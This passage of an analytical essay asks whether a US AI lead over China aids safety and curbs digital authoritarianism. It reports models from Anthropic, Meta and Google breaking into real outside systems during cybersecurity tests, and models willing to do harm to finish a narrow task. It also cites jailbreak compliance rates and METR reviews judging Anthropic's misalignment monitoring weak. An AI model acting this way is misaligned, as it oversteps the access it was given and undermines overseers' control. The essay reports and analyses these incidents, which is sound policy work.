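A 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the American AI Safety Institute, also provides direct evidence about misuse. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI to win, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to bias. The result covers only one Chinese company's models at one time.

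According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot has since removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. This is a sensible precaution for an open-weight model, because users can remove its refusals fairly easily but have to do more work to teach it what it never learned.

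The precaution had a limited effect, since Kimi's predecessor had scored only 33 per cent on the same test. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone can use the remaining ability. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was a much stronger restriction. Still, a company that was behind gave up some capability to prevent misuse, which is unexpected under the models in which laggards gamble. It also counts against treating all Chinese developers as equally careless.

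The American record is better on misuse than on accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases after searching about 141,000 records. That search missed some records, and the company did not discover the fourth case, which happened in January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

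CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real systems. Counting the swarm of OpenAI agents that alarmed Amodei, four of the leading American developers had such an incident within a year or so.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The company had described both faults in documents about earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

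No comparable reports have come from China, but their absence is weak evidence about how Chinese models behave. The American incidents are public because the companies or a government institute looked for them and published what they found. A laboratory that publishes no safety tests is unlikely to publish its accidents. The American companies are clearly more open, but nobody has properly measured whether their models are less prone to accidents.

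### What the reviewers of Anthropic's safety case found

If an American lead made AI safer, the effect should be visible at Anthropic, which talks about safety more than most developers and was ahead of its competitors for much of 2026. In August the company published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined the part about misaligned models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they were not persuaded by the safeguards or the alignment training.

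The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

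This complicates the argument that a lead provides time for safety. If the models are safe mostly because their abilities are limited, each advance that extends the lead also removes some of the protection. The lead would have to improve alignment and monitoring at least as quickly as it improved capabilities, and the reviewers did not find that it had.

A leader that means to slow down at the dangerous moment also has to recognise that moment. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. It again agrees that the danger from the mid-July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

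### Whether American companies spend the lead on each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-place team, which may well be American. Suppose an American laboratory is 0.2 ahead of the best Chinese laboratory and 0.05 ahead of another American one. If the Chinese laboratory's enmity (how much it minds losing to the leader) is 0.8, the leader could choose a safety level of up to 0.25 (0.2/0.8) without being overtaken by that laboratory. The American rival presumably minds losing less, so suppose its enmity is 0.5. To stay ahead of both, the leader then has to keep its safety level at or below 0.1 (0.05/0.5).

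Doubling the lead over China would then achieve nothing. The limit set by China would rise to 0.5, but the one set by the American rival would still be 0.1. In the original example, the American rival's limit would be the looser one only if its enmity were below 0.2, meaning it hardly cared which of the two companies won. Armstrong and colleagues use the same enmity for all teams, so this extends their model, but it follows from the same reasoning. It implies that export controls alone cannot make the leading American company much more careful while its American competitors are only a few months behind.

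Newer models have similar results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more companies causes more of a fixed pool of resources to go towards speed. It also cites Fudenberg and Koh's model of two companies that share the risk of a disaster. The companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide how capable their systems are.

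Rivalry already limits what outsiders can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a good deal of private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". That may be a good reason, because if the methods are that valuable, publishing them would help Chinese laboratories as well as American ones. But the public and other companies have to take the evaluators' conclusions largely on trust, and those companies might slow down more readily if they could see what Anthropic was doing.

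It is harder to show that competition has made American companies release models too soon. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of models like Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no developer that had. By 12 June its customers were using Fable 5, which comes with cyber safeguards. The safeguards may have been nearly ready, or pressure from competitors may have lowered the standard, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. No one has shown that haste caused the year's accidents either, and a company with no competitors can also configure a test badly.

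A company does have some room to be careful when it is ahead. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview when it could have sold it, and later delayed its next models. But a company that holds back gives up some of its short lead over its American competitors, and a longer national lead over China doesn't reduce that loss.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, and reducing enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries. American companies could do some of this among themselves, without China's cooperation. For example, they could share what they learn about models that break out of tests, which would help their competitors avoid accidents without necessarily helping them build more capable systems.

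## Whether a lead holds back digital authoritarianism

According to Biden's memorandum, American leadership helps like-minded countries and companies prevent the unchecked spread of digital authoritarianism. A lead could do this inside China, by denying the government better tools of repression, or in other countries, by giving their governments an alternative to Chinese suppliers. In both cases the argument depends on the leading democracy not using the same tools against its own people.

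### Facial recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether facial recognition helps Chinese local governments suppress unrest, and whether police spending on it makes Chinese AI companies more innovative. The study combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. About 28,000 of the contracts were between AI companies and police or other security agencies.

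Local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the technology, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

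It is harder to establish whether the technology then reduces unrest. Police buy facial recognition where people have been protesting, so a simple comparison of prefectures could make it look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which nobody controls. They used an algorithm to select the conditions that best predicted unrest, such as thunder on a day when people elsewhere in China were protesting. If facial recognition works, the same conditions should produce less unrest where the police already own a lot of it.

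Weather favourable to unrest had less effect where police had more AI. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in such weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation larger, unrest rose by 0.69, a quarter less. Where police had bought both AI and cameras, the rise was cut by about half. AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, so the result doesn't simply reflect local governments that like new technology.

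The estimate of a quarter is fairly imprecise, and in some versions it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Police choose how much AI to buy, so the prefectures that bought the most may differ from the others in ways the economists could not measure. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

Their findings on innovation count more strongly against the expectation that repression will hold China back. Two years after a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it had released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Commercial software increased too, and such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Police contracts bring in money and probably also data, which companies can reuse in other products. An American lead in frontier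 models would not affect this source of Chinese strength, because the customer is the Chinese state.

### What repression in Xinjiang needed

The most extreme use of these methods was in Xinjiang, where the authorities sent around a million people to camps and prisons. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes the main system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform drew on a central police database to compile files on much of the population, with tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. Some scores started at 100 points, and people lost points for growing a beard or being Uyghur. In one week of 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them.

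The software was crude. Engineers at Landasoft, the company that wrote it, once hurried to fix a bug so that the police could release hundreds of people. A former police officer who checked identity cards found that cameras often misidentified people. But superiors told officers that "computers cannot lie", and officers often obeyed the platform out of fear. Officials also set quotas for arrests, so the system mainly had to supply enough names and did not need to be very accurate.

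All this happened before any country had a real frontier language model, so a lead in such models could not have prevented it. Xinjiang lends some support to Anthropic's argument that powerful AI would free rulers from their dependence on human enforcers. The crackdown took nearly 100,000 new police officers and more than 7,000 police outposts, and with better AI, far fewer people might be able to do the same work. But human enforcers were a poor safeguard there. One young officer who had forced many people into the camps was eventually flagged too, and a civil servant who went along with the arrest told Kang he had been too afraid to resist.

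Language models add the ability to sort text by meaning, which keyword filters do badly. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 texts, meant for a language model that would flag politically sensitive posts. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported banning accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for help with code and sales material for a surveillance tool. The tool was meant to monitor protests in Western countries for Chinese security services, and it appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

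Models that anyone can download can easily sort posts by political sensitivity. A security agency that wants to read everything a large population writes is more likely to lack enough chips than a good enough model. Chinese police systems still depended on chips from Nvidia and Intel in 2025, according to purchasing records that Kang examined, although Nvidia says it does not work with the Chinese police. Chip export controls may therefore limit this kind of surveillance more than a lead in models does.

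A lead in AI models would matter more if some form of repression required abilities that only the newest models had. For instance, it might take the newest models to run AI agents that befriend thousands of dissidents at once and draw out their plans. A lead of a few months would then delay such repression by about as long.

### American technology in Chinese policing

A technical lead does not seem to restrain repression by itself. The United States was much further ahead in the 2000s than it is now, yet China's surveillance system did not develop slowly. Valentin Weber, who has studied Chinese police use of American technology, told Kang that at the outset "China's capability was close to zero". American companies supplied what was missing. Kang's investigation, which drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and documents and more than 100 interviews, found that these companies had "to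 a large degree designed and built" the Chinese surveillance state.

In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the Golden Shield, a national policing system for censoring the internet and tracking people the Communist Party considered troublesome. Huadi's blueprint listed "Consolidate Communist Party rule" as an aim. That August, a month after deadly riots in Xinjiang, IBM offered Chinese officials technology to "prevent problems before they happen" in a pamphlet. Landasoft began by selling i2, IBM's police analysis program, and later copied it to build the software that the Xinjiang police used. Nvidia and Intel helped China's three largest surveillance companies add AI to their cameras until American sanctions stopped them.

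Most of the companies that answered Kang said they had obeyed the law and American export controls. IBM called its past dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions". It said it had cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. German, Japanese and Korean firms also sold to the Chinese police, but much less.

The US government often helped American companies sell technology to Chinese police. For more than a decade, the US Commercial Service, an agency that promotes exports, matched American security vendors with Chinese police buyers, according to Biometric Update's *American companies fed China’s growing surveillance network, report shows*. In a follow-up investigation, the Associated Press found that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, had allowed or actively helped sales of technology to Chinese police, government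 agencies and surveillance companies.

Some of this history still supports the case for a lead. Engineers told Kang that American software in Xinjiang was irreplaceable because of its performance and because the existing systems ran on it. Withholding it could have an effect only because nobody else made anything as good. When the United States imposed sanctions in 2019, the flow of American technology slowed considerably.

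By then the camps were full and Chinese companies had learned to replace some of what they had bought. The lead gave the United States the power to refuse sales, but American officials used that power about ten years too late. Congress had banned exports of police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, but the ban does not account for newer technology or for general-purpose products, such as databases, that police can also use.

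### Who buys surveillance AI

Research on the trade in AI surveillance usually starts from an index that Steven Feldstein published at the Carnegie Endowment in 2019. It drew on about 1,300 sources and covered 75 importing countries, but Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, and he described the index as a snapshot.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, expanded this material into a database of 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones. Only 313 of Feldstein's sources recorded a sale from one country to another. The economists also searched company websites and news reports, and added firms from a list of 2,878 surveillance companies.

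China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215. China differed in which countries bought from it. The table gives the average number of deals per importing country.

| Source of the technology | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All exporting countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

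Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI in total, partly because they tend to be richer and buy more advanced technology of every kind. To allow for this, Beraja and colleagues compared purchases of surveillance AI with purchases of other advanced products, such as robots. On this comparison, weak democracies and autocracies bought more surveillance AI than expected, especially from China. American exports of surveillance AI were not skewed toward these countries, and neither were Chinese exports of other advanced technology.

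Weak democracies and autocracies, but not mature democracies, were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Their purchases had not been rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompted them. Their political institutions worsened around the time of the purchases, but this is weaker evidence that the technology causes democratic decline, because a government preparing to repress its opponents might buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. Electoral institutions did not deteriorate in mature democracies that bought the technology.

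These results support the export part of the case for a lead, since it seems to matter whether a government buys from China or the United States. But the database counts announced deals without weighting them by size, and American firms may not announce sales to autocrats. Leaving the United States out of the comparison gave similar results, but that does not show how much American companies sold without announcing it. The data also end before language models became widely available.

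The table also raises a difficulty for the Biden administration's argument, because an American lead over China does not stop German or Israeli companies from selling. About two-thirds of the deals in weak democracies and autocracies had neither a Chinese nor an American supplier. Germany, for example, was second only to China in exports of "smart city" systems, which often include public surveillance.

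Importing governments also have their own reasons to want the technology. In their 2021 article *The Beijing Effect*, the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz argued that Chinese companies promote digital infrastructure abroad and that governments in developing countries also seek it out, because they want control over data within their borders and see China's approach as a model. Erie and Streinz therefore rejected the idea that China simply exports its political system along with its equipment. They also warned that control over data may prove illusory when foreign companies build and run the systems.

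Uganda's government used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), which summarises an article in the magazine Quartz. Local organisations called for a ban, with little effect. Ugandan officials welcomed such suppliers because they let the country skip older generations of technology.

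Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* quotes an account of leaked documents about Geedge, a Chinese censorship-technology company that works with universities and adapts its strategy to different clients, much as Western surveillance firms do. A government that wants to watch its opponents is looking for this kind of supplier, and would have little reason to pay more for an American system that made surveillance harder.

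*Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the trade paper, therefore proposed treating surveillance AI like a polluting product, whose sale harms people other than the buyer and seller. That would justify rules on what companies may sell to whom, wherever the companies are based.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

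The other assumption behind the argument for a lead is that the American government will use AI as a democracy should. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought in court over who decides what that means. The fullest account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones and allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the models or enforce the rules technically.

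In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei gave up most of them but kept those on domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for the latter. He also argued that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that current statutes do not address the change. If he is right about the law, a promise to act lawfully does little to limit surveillance, because an agency may legally hold many separate records and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life that no legislator expected.

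There is also a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position, since voters elect the president and can remove him but have no control over Anthropic. In a meeting on 24 February, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), called the company's concerns understandable but said that no vendor would hold a veto over his department. Amodei agreed that the military, not companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open does not show that it planned either of the prohibited uses.

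The government went well beyond changing suppliers. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on unrelated work. In early March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

On 27 August the California court ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and that Hegseth had broken the law he relied on. The judge noted that days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide its services, which would have meant treating it as essential to national security. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

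Four weeks later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The two rulings are partly compatible, because Anthropic has no access to a model it has already delivered but could train the next one differently. The California judge, however, had found no articulable basis for believing that it would.

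On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

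Anthropic had some of the best models in the world but could not hold the government to its terms. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Close competition among American developers puts any of them at a disadvantage if it slows down or refuses a government customer. A wider national lead over China would not have helped Anthropic, because its replacements were American.

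### The safeguards in Trump's memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, while the dispute was in the courts, and it answers part of the question in the government's favour. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, with exceptions lasting up to a year. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), written as advice to clients, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects agencies to turn the policies into contract terms.

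The memorandum's ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance does not answer Amodei's objection, because it forbids only what the law or an official already forbids. EPIC, a privacy organisation, points out that Biden's memorandum came with a framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk. Trump's memorandum contains nothing comparable. It orders officials to write a new governance policy within 90 days, which could fill the gap, but it gives little detail about what the policy should contain.

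EPIC also objects to a passage on protecting the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too. The wording matters because, according to Kang, AI systems already help American authorities track and detain migrants, and Trump has rolled back a Biden order meant to protect civil rights from new surveillance technology.

Two former officials defend parts of the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that a government that cannot build frontier models itself has to secure control through contracts and its own testing. He thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, thinks the memorandum continues more of Biden's policy than the rhetoric suggests,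 and he approves of making commanders accountable for how their forces use AI.

Neither Nguyen nor Horowitz thinks the text is enough. Nguyen says it does not settle who decides the limits on surveillance, and he wants Congress to write the ban into law. Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of accountability, because such a policy works only if those enforcing it respect other institutions. Their doubts fit what happened to the previous memorandum. Biden's safeguards were executive policy, and a new president replaced them after 19 months without needing a vote.

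### Whether democracies correct their abuses

Defenders of an American lead can grant all this and reply that democracies have courts, a free press and elections to correct abuses, while China does not. The case at the centre of Kang's investigation shows how much that difference can matter. In 2015 the Yangs, a farming family in eastern China, persuaded a judge that local officials had seized their land illegally. Within weeks, police rounded up hundreds of human rights lawyers they had identified through the Golden Shield, and officials told the family that the judgment would be overturned. The family kept petitioning, and police kept tracking and seizing them.

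Anthropic, by contrast, sued the president's administration, and nobody arrested its lawyers. It won one case and is still contesting the other. But the courts were slow to help and reluctant to second-guess the military. In April the Washington court declined to suspend the designation while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed the company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict, and sided with the government. Anthropic could also afford a long lawsuit and knew what the government had done to it. A person under secret surveillance usually doesn't know about it and so can't challenge it in court.

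The press eventually exposed the sales to Chinese police, but the sales continued. Reporters published Cisco documents about the Golden Shield in 2008 and Congress demanded explanations, but IBM began working with Huadi the following year. After the 2025 investigation, politicians from both parties called for action, and Senator Josh Hawley wanted to summon the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025). Yet between September 2024 and September 2025, four attempts in Congress to stop Chinese customers from renting restricted American chips through cloud services failed after more than 100 lobbyists had weighed in. The House passed such a measure in January 2026, but it stalled in the Senate.

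Elections do least to correct abuses when the victims cannot vote, as with Uyghurs whom police tracked with American software, or migrants in the United States. Elections can also bring in leaders who remove safeguards. AI could weaken this check further, because a government that can easily identify journalists' sources and protest organisers can deter them before voters learn of a scandal. *From Democracies to Autocracies: How AI Systems Enable Authoritarianism by Design* (2026) cites British police use of live facial recognition as well as Chinese predictive policing.

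So the reply is right that American abuses are easier to correct than Chinese ones, which is a good reason to prefer American leadership to Chinese. But it is a weaker reason to expect that abuses will be corrected in time, particularly if they harm foreigners or stay secret.

### What a longer lead would change

If American models were two years ahead of China's instead of a few months, Chinese security agencies would have to wait longer for new abilities, and Washington could threaten to withhold more important products. Both would be real gains that depend on a lead in models or chips. But the police in Xinjiang would keep their cameras and databases, and foreign governments could still buy similar systems from China or elsewhere.

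Limiting those sales would require export rules that cover ordinary software and cloud services when the customer is a police force with a record of repression. The rules would have to bind companies in Germany, Israel, Japan and other supplier countries as well as American ones. Mature democracies could also set conditions on suppliers' sales elsewhere when they buy from them. Suppliers would have reason to accept, since mature democracies made about twice as many purchases per country as other governments in the trade data.

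Congress could write the limits that Anthropic tried to keep in its contract into law whether the United States was ahead of China in AI or behind, because those limits don't depend on exports or on the quality of anyone's models. The law would then bind every supplier and the government itself.

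## Whether China is racing and what it would agree to

China's government plainly wants to be a leading power in AI, but there is much less evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. By late 2026 it had agreed to talk about the dangers of AI but to little else. People who want the United States to hold its lead mostly assume that China is determined to overtake it, while people who oppose racing mostly assume that Chinese leaders would hold back if American leaders did.

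### Plans and targets

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The plan called for building a first-mover advantage, which sounds like a race, but it also called for laws, ethical norms and safety assessments. It predates large language models, so it is little evidence of how Chinese leaders see them.

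The "AI+" programme, which the State Council launched in August 2025, is better evidence. Its headline targets are for adoption, with smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no date for reaching AGI. These priorities fit Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion much better than they fit a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage. But a country short of chips has reason to stress adoption whatever it ultimately wants, because it can compete there.

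In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to developing AGI and to guard against the risks. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the instruction may be less ambitious than it looks in translation.

### Where the money and chips go

The largest state investments have gone to chipmaking. In 2024 China set up the third round of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in January 2025 it added an AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). The two funds are spread over several years and together come to less than a tenth of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. This comparison understates the Chinese effort because it leaves out private companies, local governments, cheap electricity and police contracts,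 and no outsider has a reliable total.

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He attributed this to China's wish to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that believed the first superintelligence would dominate the world would presumably want every good chip it could get immediately, but Beijing seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers.

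Chinese companies may instead have shown little interest in the H200 because they had been renting better chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict that access too. If orders for the H200 now rise sharply, the earlier lack of interest will have been weak evidence about Chinese intentions.

Rendall and colleagues add that China does not show the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, which a state hiding its progress would be unlikely to allow. But Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and in early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

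### What the army, the laboratories and the party say

Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI is used in weapons, planning and command. China's government said in its 2019 defence white paper that this kind of war was on the horizon. Elsa Kania found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that some Chinese military thinkers expected combat to become too fast for human decisions. The Chinese army's purchases of DeepSeek models for drone swarms suggest that it plans to act on these ideas. But the Pentagon wants much the same thing, and neither military needs superintelligence for it. So although these writings are good evidence of military competition, they do little to show that China is racing to build AGI.

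American companies have done most to promote the story of an AI race, but some leaders of Chinese laboratories also talk about building AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as his company's aim. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI only a starting point and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu was speaking at Alibaba's own cloud conference, though, and had a commercial interest in encouraging demand for computing power. A company's ambition is also not a state programme, though it would matter more if the state gave one laboratory a large share of the country's chips.

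In November 2026, an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk yet in such an authoritative outlet. Party officials use Qiushi to explain the official line, so the essay shows at least that such fears are now respectable within the party, though it does not commit anyone to spend money or hold back a model.

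Only two months earlier, in the week when the heads of American AI companies were calling for slower development, the Foreign Ministry had rebuffed them and warned against "spreading panic", according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. Chinese leaders may have become more worried in those two months. Or they may believe in the danger but still suspect that an American proposal to slow down, made alongside demands for tighter chip controls, is meant to keep China behind.

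### What outsiders cannot observe

Nobody outside the leadership knows what the Politburo says in private about superintelligence, or whether its members agree. Foreigners can't easily tell what a Chinese data centre is computing, how capable unreleased Chinese models are, or what the army has asked companies to build. A government that had decided to race would have good reason to hide it, particularly while the United States still controlled the best chips.

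The lack of visible racing is limited evidence that China isn't racing. It is much stronger evidence against a very large project, which would be hard to hide, than against a small one or a decision to race later. Chinese officials face the same uncertainty about the United States. They can read Trump's posts about winning, but they can't see whether an unreleased American model is about to automate AI research.

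### China's account of the controls and its proposals for the world

American officials describe export controls as protection against a dangerous rival, while Chinese officials and commentators describe them as an attempt to stop China from developing. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese commentators largely agreed that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary welcoming the talks with Washington, argues that technology barriers raise the cost of innovation everywhere and leave less room for cooperation. The Chinese account is self-serving, since China would gain from looser controls, but the small number of H200 orders suggests that it is partly true.

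China wants rules for AI to come from a body that includes most of the world. President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to Asia Times, China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. These offers appeal to countries that fear being shut out and help Chinese companies find customers.

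The Trump administration opposes all of this. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In November the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI. *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (Yicai, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked about the declaration, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. She was objecting to the same like-minded cooperation that Biden's memorandum promised.

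China's proposals concentrate on access, standards and shared benefits. None of them would require China to develop its most capable models more slowly.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first talks in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The plan had been to cover AI, trade and rare earths within several hours.

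Days later, on 24 September, Xi visited the White House. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit brought no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which also differ on whether the next exchange would happen "by" or "in" November.

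Neither government said what an incident is. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, Stan reports, but the White House's fact sheet does not define the term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations blamed a lack of time, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to Chinese state media. The post proposes that in November the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

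It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, still described the exchange as set for November. Neither government seems to have announced a session, although officials may have held one quietly. Abiri argues that incident reports help only after something goes wrong, and that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

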